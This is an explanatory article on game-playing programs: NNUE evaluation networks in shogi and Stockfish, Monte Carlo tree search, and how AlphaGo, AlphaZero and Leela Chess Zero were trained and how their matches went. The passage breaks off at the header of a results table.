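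Ponanza, a shogi program by Issei Yamamoto, beat Takayuki Yamasaki 2–0 in 2016. In 2017 it faced Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin, the oldest title in professional shogi. It won the first game on 1 April in 71 moves and the second on 20 May in 94. The organisers then ended the series.

Two games are little evidence of the size of the gap, but Ponanza had won all seven of its Denou-sen games since 2013. If each game had been an even contest with no draws, the chance of winning all seven would have been 1 in 128.

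By then, some of the best programs no longer learned mainly from human moves. Elmo, which won the world championship in May 2017 and lost a match to DeepMind's AlphaZero later that year, trained on positions from computer play. Its training combined the score from a search of each position with the result of the game. Its evaluation function was still linear.

### NNUE

Yu Nasu set out to replace the linear evaluation function with a neural network that would run just as fast. As Nasu (2018) explains in *高速に差分計算可能なニューラルネットワーク型将棋評価関数*, an arrangement of pieces can be strong in one situation and useless in another, and a weighted sum cannot express this directly. Large networks can, but they were slow, and no shogi program that used one on ordinary hardware had come close to the best linear programs.

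Nasu called the design *NNUE*, an efficiently updatable neural network, with the initials in reverse order. Each input represents a combination of the square of a player's own king and the type, owner and location of one other piece, on the board or in hand. It is 1 if that combination is present and 0 otherwise. There are 81 × 1,548 = 125,388 inputs for each player, but only 38 equal 1 at any time, one for each piece other than the kings.

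Each input has 256 weights. For each player, the program adds up the weights of the inputs that equal 1, plus a set of constants, to get 256 sums. It puts the sums of the player to move first and the opponent's second, so their order indicates whose turn it is. Three more layers then turn these 512 numbers into 32 numbers, then another 32, then a single score.

In the forum thread *Don't understand NNUE*, H. G. Muller points out that the first layer amounts to tables of piece values by square, with a different table for each king position. Each of the 256 sums is therefore a linear evaluation of its own. The network as a whole is nonlinear because, between layers, it replaces any negative number with 0 and any number above 1 with 1.

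Suppose one of the sums measures the attack on a king, and a gold general near that king adds 0.4 to it. If the attacker has no other pieces nearby, the sum is −0.5 without the gold general and −0.1 with it. The network replaces negative sums with 0, so the gold general has no effect. If other attackers have already brought the sum up to 0, the gold general raises it to 0.4.

### Counting the savings

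The program does not have to compute the first layer again after every move. It stores the sums for each position it searches and adjusts them for the next one:

new sums = old sums − weights of inputs that became 0 + weights of inputs that became 1

When a pawn advances, one input for each player changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts 256 weights and adds 256 for each player, or 1,024 operations in all. A drop takes the same number of operations. A capture takes twice as many, because the captured piece also moves from the board to the capturer's hand.

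The table counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication by a weight as one operation, using the layer sizes in Nasu's network.

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| First layer, using every input | 64,198,656 |
| First layer, using only the inputs equal to 1 | 19,456 |
| First layer, updated after a move without a capture | 1,024 |
| First layer, updated after a capture | 2,048 |
| All later layers | 17,440 |

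These updates apply when a piece other than a king moves. A king move changes every input for that king's owner, so the program must rebuild that player's 256 sums, which takes 9,728 operations. The opponent's sums stay the same unless the king captures something.

Most of the saving comes from ignoring the zeros, which cuts the work in the first layer about 3,300-fold. Updating the stored sums cuts that layer's work another 19-fold for a typical move, but it only halves the total for the whole network, from 36,896 operations to 18,464, because the later layers still need 17,440.

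This understates the benefit, because reading memory can take longer than the arithmetic. The first layer's weights take up about 64 megabytes, so many of them will not be in the processor's fastest memory. An ordinary update fetches only four separate blocks of weights, while a rebuild fetches 76. The later layers are tiny, and the processor can do 32 of their multiplications with one instruction. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that a program could search about as many positions per second as with the linear function.

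Speed is especially valuable in alpha-beta search, because a program that evaluates positions faster can search deeper in the same time. The search moves through the tree one ply at a time, so each new position differs by a single move from one with stored sums. To take a move back, the program returns to the earlier sums. Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which are fastest when they evaluate many positions together. Evaluating positions in batches does not suit alpha-beta search, because the score of one position often decides whether the program needs to look at the next.

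### From shogi to Stockfish

Shogi programmers had already borrowed from chess. YaneuraOu, an open-source shogi engine by Motohiro Isozaki, uses a search based on Stockfish's. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the shogi programmer Hisayori Noda added NNUE to Stockfish in 2019, partly to give back to the Stockfish community. Isozaki predicted a gain of around 100 Elo points.

The test results were close to the prediction. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports tests from August 2020 that compared NNUE with the handmade evaluation function, which the developers had tuned over many years. NNUE gained 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games with one processor thread per engine, and 89.5 over 40,000 games with eight. The margin of error was about 2 points in both tests.

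Both versions had the same thinking time, so these gains already account for the time spent running the network. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version searched more than 50 million positions per second, about half as many as the old one, but its better judgement more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish 12, released that September, combined the network with other tuning and was about 130 points stronger than version 11, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

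The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored with a search of moderate depth, rather than from expert moves. They learned to predict those scores without searching. When Stockfish then used a network to score the leaves of a new search, each leaf's score already reflected some of the moves that could follow.

### Current engines

A network trained this way also learns the mistakes in its training scores, so later versions of Stockfish used more positions and better scores. Stockfish 13, released in early 2021, had a network trained on billions of positions. For version 14, released later that year, the developers began working with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, a long-time rival and open-source engine whose much larger network runs on graphics processors.

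Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026. Its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network, according to Stockfish (2026). Training a small network to reproduce a larger one's output is called *distillation*. Leela's network is too slow for Stockfish to use in its own search, but it has to score each training position only once.

Recent networks also have inputs for threats, which record which pieces attack which others, in addition to inputs for the positions of the pieces. Version 19 dropped some redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Like Bonanza's features for a king and two other pieces, these let even the first layer respond to combinations of pieces. The developers also removed a second, smaller network that earlier versions had used in some positions, because it sometimes misjudged them.

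In the developers' tests, version 19 was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. It won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. These gains come from changes to both the search and the network, so they do not measure the improvement in evaluation alone.

The leading shogi programs follow two main designs, which Shiba (芝) and Noda (野田) distinguish by hardware in *将棋AIの進化と最前線*. One runs on ordinary processors and combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE network. The other runs a larger network on graphics processors, usually with a different kind of search.

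Both approaches have won the world championship in recent years. The program dlshogi, which uses a large network, won in 2022 and 2023. Takenobu Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*, reports that dlshogi finished second in 2024 behind a program called "Hey, you wanna be a CSA member?". Noda, who had brought NNUE to Stockfish, was on that year's winning team.

Programs still use Nasu's inputs, often with a larger first layer. *rshogi-core 0.2.0*, a software library for shogi engines, supports networks with the same 125,388 inputs and 512 or 1,024 sums per player instead of 256. Suisho, one of the best-known NNUE programs, remains among the strongest. In June 2026 a test version had 157 wins and 17 losses on a public server at the University of Tokyo.

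The 2026 championship took place in Kawasaki from 3 to 5 May. Hisui, a first-time entrant, won from a field of 55 programs (Hiru News, *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*). In the final league, where eight programs all played each other, the player who moved first scored 83.9%. The league had only 28 games, which is a small sample, but later events point the same way. Morooka reported in November that first movers were winning about 80% of games at computer tournaments even with a handicap (*将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に。もはや“先手必勝”も時間の問題、大会運営も困難に*, 2026).

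These results have led to speculation that shogi is a forced win for the first player. They do not prove it, since programs that share training methods and opening analysis may share weaknesses in defence, but they suggest that moving first is a larger advantage in shogi than human results had indicated. In chess, White's advantage is usually too small to prevent a draw between strong engines. Draws are much rarer in shogi, so a small early lead is more likely to decide the game.

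## Tree search guided by a neural network

Programs with large networks, such as Leela Chess Zero and dlshogi, replace alpha-beta search with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which needs to examine far fewer positions. MCTS began in Go as a way to play without an evaluation function.

### Searching one line at a time

Rémi Coulom introduced the method with his Go program Crazy Stone, which he describes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). The program stores a small tree and adds to it one line at a time. Each round, or *simulation*, has four steps.

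1. *Selection.* Start at the current position and move down the stored tree. At each position, choose a move by a rule that favours moves with good results so far and moves with few tries.
2. *Expansion.* On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. *Playout.* From there, play random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. *Backup.* Go back up the path and update every position on it. Each one stores how many simulations have passed through it and their average result.

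Because the game is zero-sum, the sign of the result changes at every ply on the way up.

Crazy Stone's selection rule was partly the product of trial and error. Later in 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied one with a proof behind it. They treated each position as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. Their algorithm, *UCT* (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), chooses the move with the largest

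Q + C × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that chose the move, n is their number, N is the number of simulations through the position, and the constant C sets how much the program explores. The second term shrinks when the program tries a move and slowly grows while it tries others, so the program never gives up on a move for good.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The best move at each position gets a growing share of the simulations, so the position's average approaches that move's value, and the averages throughout the tree approach the minimax values.

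In the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree, a 2007 result that Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) recount in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In the first experiments, however, UCT found the right move after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta search. These experiments used random trees with two moves per position and 20 plies, and others with eight moves and 8 plies. In these artificial games, every move had a hidden value and the sign of the total decided the winner, so a single move usually made only a small difference.

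### Why it worked in Go

Go had been hard for programs only partly because of the size of its game tree. Coulom points out that Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of legal moves per position. Yet the methods that worked in chess had not produced a 9×9 Go program that could beat experienced players.

The bigger problem was evaluating positions. Players place stones to surround territory, but a lead in territory is often balanced by the opponent's better-placed stones, so counting territory in the middle of a game is much less useful than counting pieces in chess. Go positions are also rarely quiet, so a search has no natural place to stop. Playouts avoid both problems because the program only has to score finished games. The random moves are bad, but equally bad for both sides, so the player with the better position tends to win more of the playouts.

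Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program, with four minutes per game, and 36% with sixteen. Coulom found that its wins came from better judgement of the whole board. Most of its losses came from long tactical sequences that GNU Go handled easily.

Progress was quick after that. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012), the strongest conventional programs had reached 6 kyu on the KGS Go server. By 2012, the MCTS program Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher and in the top 5% of the server's players. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. Professionals were still far ahead on the full 19×19 board. Zen beat one in 2010, but it started with six handicap stones.

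### Shallow traps in chess

In chess, MCTS programs remained much weaker than alpha-beta programs. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) traced much of the difference to *shallow traps*, which are moves that let the opponent force a win within a few plies. In a level-5 trap, the opponent can force the win within five plies.

To win from a level-5 trap, the opponent must find three good moves in a row. If only one of 30 legal moves wins each time, random play finds all three about once in 27,000 attempts. The other playouts make the position look normal, whereas a full search to six plies always finds the loss.

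Ramanujan and colleagues looked for such traps in 200 games between grandmasters. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions contained a trap of level 5 or less. They then let UCT examine as many positions as a minimax search would need to find the trap. The table shows UCT's scores in four chess positions, one for each trap level, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the trap | Correct score for the trap |
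|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 | −1 |

UCT ranked the trap below its preferred move every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the gap was tiny. More searching helped little. When the search started from the trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, UCT recognised the level-3 trap, but its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15. It found level-7 traps in some runs and missed them in others. In the level-5 case, it spent nearly 70% of its time more than five plies deep, following promising lines far past the point where the game should have ended.

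Ramanujan and colleagues argued that traps must be rare in Go because the result depends on territory across the whole board, so one bad move is unlikely to end a game abruptly. They did not count traps in Go, but their argument seems right. Still, Crazy Stone's losses show that MCTS has tactical problems in Go too.

Nguyen and Ramanujan later used deep Stockfish searches to measure how often chess moves other than the best one change which side is ahead. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of these alternatives did. The researchers ignored draws and counted even a tiny lead as a win, so their results exaggerate how often one move decides a game.

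They also studied artificial games in which any wrong move by the winning side loses. In these games, UCT can choose worse moves when it searches more, even if every leaf's score is exact. Their proof applies only to extreme exploration, with C at about 330 or more for a search of 100 simulations, but their experiments suggest the problem also occurs in a range of other settings.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the basic structure of MCTS and added two neural networks (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

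The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, and the search concentrates on the more probable ones. The network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. It matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous result. Earlier programs had also used expert games to guide their search, but with much simpler models.

The *value network* estimates the result of the game from a given position, so the program no longer had to rely on playouts alone to judge a leaf. When the researchers trained it on whole human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by just one stone and share the same result. They fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

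AlphaGo scored each leaf by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. With this combination, it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only some of the components.

The researchers had also trained a policy network through self-play. Without search, it beat the network that imitated humans in more than 80% of games. But the imitation network worked better inside AlphaGo's search, presumably because human players choose a more varied set of good moves. When a network puts nearly all its probability on one move, the search considers few alternatives.

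AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in a match in Seoul. Plaat recalls that experts had expected a program to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level.

### The selection rule

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the playouts and replaced the two networks with a single one that outputs both a policy and a value, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network once. It stores the move probabilities for later selections and passes the value back up the tree in place of a playout's result.

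At each position on the way down, the program chooses the move with the largest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the simulations that chose this move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as seen by the player choosing.
- P is the probability that the policy gives the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have chosen any move from this position.
- n is the number that have chosen this move.
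- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1.5, and 100 simulations have gone through a position with three moves. For *A*, the bonus (the part of the formula after Q) is 1.5 × 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.123.

| Move | n | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 60 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.323 |
| *B* | 30 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.295 |
| *C* | 10 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.273 | 0.353 |

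*C* has the lowest average, but the program has tried it so rarely that its bonus puts it first. If the new line through *C* returns −0.4, the average for *C* falls to (10 × 0.08 − 0.4) / 11 = 0.036. Its bonus also falls, because n is now 11, and its new score is 0.288. *A* now has the highest score, 0.324, so the program tries it next. If *A* and *B* keep returning their current averages, *A* gets 15 simulations and *B* gets one before the program tries *C* again.

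In UCT, an untried move has an infinite bonus, so the program must try every legal move before trying any of them twice. In Go, that can take 250 simulations at the root alone. With the newer rule, a move to which the policy gives a very low probability may never be tried. If a move has a probability of 0.001 and the program sets its Q to 0 until it has been tried, its bonus reaches 0.2, the average for *A*, only after about 18,000 simulations. The policy saves a great deal of work when it is right, but when it gives a strong move a very low probability, the program can take a long time to try that move.

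### Averaging and minimax

In minimax, a position's value comes from a single leaf, so one bad estimate can decide it. Suppose a player has ten moves that are all worth 0, and the network's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.15 on average, entirely because of error. The mean of the ten scores has no such bias, and its standard deviation is about 0.03. Minimax repeats the problem at every ply because it always picks the best score for the player to move, which favors overrated moves.

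*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) offers a plausible explanation for why MCTS suited AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. A network can make large errors in unexpected positions. MCTS averages evaluations, so these errors tend to cancel over a big subtree, while minimax carries the largest ones up to the root. Silver and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate this effect.

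Coulom had measured something similar with random playouts on a 9×9 board, which has 81 points. After 128 simulations, taking the value of the best-looking move overestimated a position by an average of 37 points. The plain average was about 3 points too low because it included simulations of bad moves. With about 65,000 or more simulations, the best move's value was more accurate than the average. Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted from averaging towards minimax as the number of simulations grew.

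If the network misjudges a certain kind of position, and most lines lead to positions of that kind, averaging the leaf evaluations will not remove the error. Gelly and colleagues describe the same problem with playouts, where better but more predictable moves can weaken a program because the same mistakes recur.

Averages are also slow to reflect a refutation. In the same example, suppose the opponent has a forced win after *A*, so that every line through *A* tried after the poor result for *C* returns −1. Minimax would lower *A* to −1 as soon as it found the win. The average for *A* drops only from 0.20 to 0.18 after the first of these lines, and to 0.16 after the second. This makes the program try *B* next, but *A* still has the highest average of the three.

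This example makes the task too easy for MCTS, because it assumes that the program already follows the winning reply every time. In practice, the program first has to find that reply among the others, as in the chess traps. A good policy network helps a lot by giving the reply a high probability from the start.

A program can make good use of a neural network without averaging values, as Stockfish does with NNUE. The program Athénan allows a closer comparison with MCTS because it also expands the most promising line first, but it backs up minimax values and has no policy network. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) report in *Minibal* that Athénan has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs, and that it outperforms AlphaZero in many games. But the two systems also learn differently, so these results do not show which way of backing up values is better.

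### Choosing the move

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations at the root, whereas the original UCT played the move with the highest average result. The two rules usually pick the same move, since the search runs more simulations on moves with good averages.

They can disagree when the program has barely examined a move. Suppose a fourth move, *D*, has had two simulations that returned 0.5 and 0.3. Its average of 0.40 is twice that of *A*, but one more result of −0.4 would cut it to 0.13. Coulom warned that when there are many moves and few simulations, the move with the highest value is probably just the luckiest. A move has to keep scoring well to collect many simulations, whereas one lucky result can raise its average.

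The simulation count changes even more slowly after a refutation than the average does. After the two losing lines in the earlier example, *A* has 62 simulations and *B* has 30. *B* needs at least 33 more to overtake *A*, and if time runs out first, the program plays the losing move.

With more time, the search can settle on a different move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, shows AlphaZero's search tree for one move in a game against Stockfish, at five stages from 100 to 1,000,000 simulations. The search explored advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually moved a pawn to d5 and won the game.

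## How AlphaZero learned chess and shogi from self-play

AlphaZero's network started with random weights and improved only through games the program played against itself. It used no human games, opening book or handmade evaluation function. Silver and colleagues released a preprint about it in December 2017 and published a fuller account in *Science* a year later, with new matches under different conditions.

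Other programs had learned chess from self-play before AlphaZero. Meep, one of several that Silver and colleagues list in the preprint, also started from random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. But Meep used alpha-beta search, and people had chosen the features in its linear evaluation function, whereas AlphaZero learned which features of a position mattered.

### The training loop

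Self-play and training run side by side.

1. At each position in a self-play game, run a search of 800 simulations.
2. Give each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations at the root. Call this list of probabilities π. Choose a move at random according to π and play it.
3. When the game ends, store every position with its π and the result *z*. The result is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
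4. Take a batch of 4,096 stored positions. Adjust the network's weights to bring its policy **p** closer to π and its value *v* closer to *z*.
5. Use the updated network in the next games.

AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only after the network beat the previous best by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

Step 4 reduces a single number, the *loss*:

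l = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and *c* is a constant. The middle term multiplies each move's probability in π by the logarithm of its probability in **p** and adds up the results.

In the earlier example, the policy gave moves *A*, *B* and *C* probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gave them 60, 30 and 10 simulations. If the program stopped there, π would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the network's value was 0.2 and the player to move won the game, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.6 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 0.938, which would fall to its minimum of 0.898 if **p** matched π. Training on this position therefore raises the probability of *A*, lowers that of *C*, and raises the value.

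The result of one game is weak evidence of a position's value, since the winner may have blundered and recovered. Over many games the effects of such blunders average out. If the player to move won 50 games from similar positions, drew 30 and lost 20, the value that minimises the squared error is the average result, 0.3. The last term of the loss keeps the weights small, as the penalty does in Hoki and Kaneko's shogi program.

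### Why the search can teach the network

The policy **p** is a guess made from the current position alone. The search starts from this guess but also evaluates hundreds of later positions, so it can find that a natural-looking move loses a piece three plies later. It then runs more simulations on other moves, and π differs from **p**. By training to predict π, the network learns some of what the search found, so the next search starts from a better guess and can use its 800 simulations on less obvious lines. If the network trained on its own policy instead, **p** would already match the target and training would have no error to correct.

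At first the network's values are meaningless, so the search has little useful information except the rules, which score finished games exactly. The clearest training signal therefore comes from positions near the end of a game, where a search may reach checkmate. Once the network recognises those positions, searches that start a few plies earlier can use its values, and the knowledge spreads back towards the opening. This resembles retrograde analysis, with estimates in place of exact values. A search of 800 simulations is not guaranteed to improve on every guess the network makes, since it can miss shallow traps in chess, but training can still progress if the search is better on average.

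Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who played only against Stockfish would lose every game, so *z* would be −1 for every position and would not distinguish good moves from bad. If there are no draws, the result of a game between equal players carries one bit of information, compared with an average of 0.08 bits when one player wins 99% of the time. KnightCap, an earlier chess program, did reach master level by training against a strong computer opponent, but its programmers had given it sensible piece values to start with.

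### Exploration noise

A program that plays itself may never try a move to which its policy gives a very low probability. AlphaZero's random choice of moves in step 2 helps only with moves that the search has already tried. AlphaZero therefore also adds noise to the policy at the root of each search. The noise comes from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces a random list of probabilities adding up to 1. AlphaGo Zero, whose settings AlphaZero mostly kept, gave the policy a weight of three quarters and the noise a weight of one quarter.

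In the earlier example, the program first tried a move with a probability of 0.001 after about 18,000 simulations, far more than the 800 in a training search. If the noise value for that move is 0.2, its probability becomes 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.051, and the program tries it after about seven simulations. If the move turns out well, the search gives it more simulations and the network learns to assign it a higher probability.

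The distribution has one parameter, set to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Lower values concentrate the noise on a smaller share of the moves. Silver and colleagues scaled the parameter roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves, so that the noise would not spread too thinly in games with many moves.

### Representing positions and moves

The network receives a position as a stack of *planes*, which are grids the size of the board. One plane marks the squares that hold the player's own knights, for example, and another marks the opponent's. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it.

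| | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|
| Planes for pieces on the board | 12 | 28 |
| Planes for pieces in hand | – | 14 |
| Planes for repetitions | 2 | 3 |
| Total for eight positions | 112 | 360 |
| Planes for other information | 7 | 2 |
| All input planes | 119 | 362 |
| Kinds of move from each square | 73 | 139 |
| Moves the network can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 |

In both games, the other information includes the player's colour and the number of moves so far. Chess also needs four planes for castling rights and one for progress towards the fifty-move rule.

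The network represents a chess move as the square the piece starts from and one of 73 ways to move it. These are 56 moves of up to seven squares in one of eight directions, 8 knight moves, and 9 pawn promotions to a rook, bishop or knight. Promotion to a queen counts as an ordinary move. With 64 squares, this makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 moves.

For each of the 81 squares, the shogi encoding has 64 moves along straight lines and 2 knight moves, because a shogi knight only jumps forwards. Another 66 are the same moves with promotion, and 7 represent dropping each type of piece on the square. This makes 81 × 139 = 11,259 moves. Most are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. When the researchers used a plain list of moves for chess and shogi instead, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

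The network was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small sets of weights at every point on the board. This suits Go, where a local pattern of stones usually means much the same anywhere. It suits chess less well, since a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the board in one move. The researchers still used the same network design for Go, chess and shogi.

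### Hardware and training time

DeepMind generated the self-play games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks). Another 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network according to the preprint, or 16 according to the *Science* paper. The reported training times for chess and shogi do not differ between the papers.

| | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|
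| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million |
| Time per 800-simulation search | 40 ms | 80 ms |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Time taken to overtake the reference program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) |

Chess training took nine hours because many TPUs generated games in parallel; a single TPU would have needed about five years to generate them. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, a total of 2.9 billion positions, or about 65 for each chess game.

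Each game had its own network, so nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess helped it in shogi. But the researchers used the same settings for all three games, except for the noise and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps. Silver and colleagues report that repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky start.

### The 2017 matches

In the preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 and 100 against Elmo, with one minute per move. It won 28 of the games against Stockfish, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72, for a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo points. In another 1,200 games against Stockfish, starting from twelve popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

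The margin in shogi was much larger. AlphaZero won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points.

AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs and searched 80,000 positions per second in chess and 40,000 in shogi. Stockfish searched 70 million per second in chess and Elmo 35 million in shogi, each 875 times as many as AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero's selective search to the human-like approach that Shannon proposed in 1950.

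### Objections to the match conditions

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, which Pineta reposted on the chess site Lichess. He said Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when the program should spend more time on a move, and a fixed minute per move made this work useless. He added that DeepMind had used a year-old version with more search threads than anyone had properly tested. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), the AI researcher Jose Camacho Collados also found the time limit odd, since most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game.

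Critics also complained about Stockfish's memory, according to chess24. Stockfish had one gigabyte for its transposition table (ChessBase mistakenly gives 32 megabytes). At 70 million positions per second, a one-minute search covers 4.2 billion positions, which leaves about a quarter of a byte for each. Stockfish must have overwritten most of its stored results.

### The 2018 matches

For the *Science* paper, DeepMind gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so that Stockfish could vary how long it spent on each move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, in the configuration used at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess engines.

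AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, drew 839 and lost 6. Its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, with a standard error of about 4. The 2017 lead of 100 points had a standard error of about 17, so the drop is probably not just luck. The critics seem to have been right that the original conditions hurt Stockfish, but better conditions did not reverse the result. The comparison is not exact, because the hardware and AlphaZero's training setup had changed too.

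DeepMind also tested the other objections. AlphaZero won matches against the development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a version with a strong opening book. It also won matches that started from common human openings or from the positions used at the 2016 TCEC.

AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, and 98.2% of those in which it moved first. It also won a match at the faster time limits of the computer shogi championship and a match against another strong program, Aperyqhapaq.

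In these matches AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second in both games, compared with 60 million for Stockfish and 25 million for Elmo. When the researchers cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's, AlphaZero searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions and still won the match. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, it won 46% of the shogi games.

These ratios make AlphaZero look more efficient than it was, because its large network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate each position than Stockfish or Elmo did. There is no neutral way to equalise the hardware, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero would be very slow without them or similar chips. DeepMind never released the program, so nobody else could repeat the matches.

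In January 2020, the Stockfish project announced that version 11, which still had a handmade evaluation function, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. That is nearly three times AlphaZero's lead in the 2018 match. But gains measured against an engine's own older versions often shrink against other opponents, so this does not prove that Stockfish had overtaken the original AlphaZero.

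### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

Both papers describe AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) rejected that description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He divided the sources of intelligence into experience and three built-in kinds: algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. Programmers had given AlphaZero tree search, the rules of the game and a network laid out like the board.

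Marcus contrasted AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which learned from the screen and the score without being given the rules or a tree search. He suspected, without a test result to confirm it, that the Atari program would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaZero and its predecessors owed part of their success to built-in structure. He also pointed out that people can learn a new game's rules or adapt to a different board size, while AlphaZero would need new programming or retraining.

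Silver and colleagues do not mention Marcus in the 2018 paper, but they define *tabula rasa* as learning without human knowledge or data specific to the domain. Their evidence is that one algorithm mastered several games. Tree search is compatible with this definition because it contains nothing specific to chess. Their aim was generality. David Silver told reporters that AlphaGo had been "the beginning of the journey to build a general-purpose learning system" (VentureBeat, 2018).

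The rules, however, are plainly knowledge about chess. Silver and colleagues had already listed them in the preprint, along with the grid layout, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length based on typical games, so the two sides hardly disagree about what DeepMind built in. AlphaZero was given a complete description of the game and a search method suited to such games, but no human advice about how to play well.

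Marcus's more important point is that success at chess, shogi and Go suggests the same method will work for other two-player, zero-sum games with perfect information and no chance, but does not show that it will work for tasks without those properties. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules, which addressed part of the objection, but it still used tree search.

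### Leela Chess Zero

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero, an open reproduction of AlphaZero, in January 2018. It began as an adaptation of Leela Zero, a similar project for Go. It relied on volunteers rather than thousands of TPUs. They downloaded the latest network, generated self-play games on their own computers and sent the games back. By June 2025 the project had collected more than 2.5 billion games.

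In its first TCEC season, in April 2018, Leela lost 25 of its 28 games in the lowest division, drew two, and won one only because its opponent crashed. Less than a year later it reached the Superfinal, a 100-game match between the season's two best engines, and lost to Stockfish by one point. This was strong evidence that the method worked outside DeepMind, with code that anyone could inspect.

The table shows every Superfinal between the two engines through September 2025. The figures for Stockfish's victories come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

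| Season | Ended | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Final score (Stockfish–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
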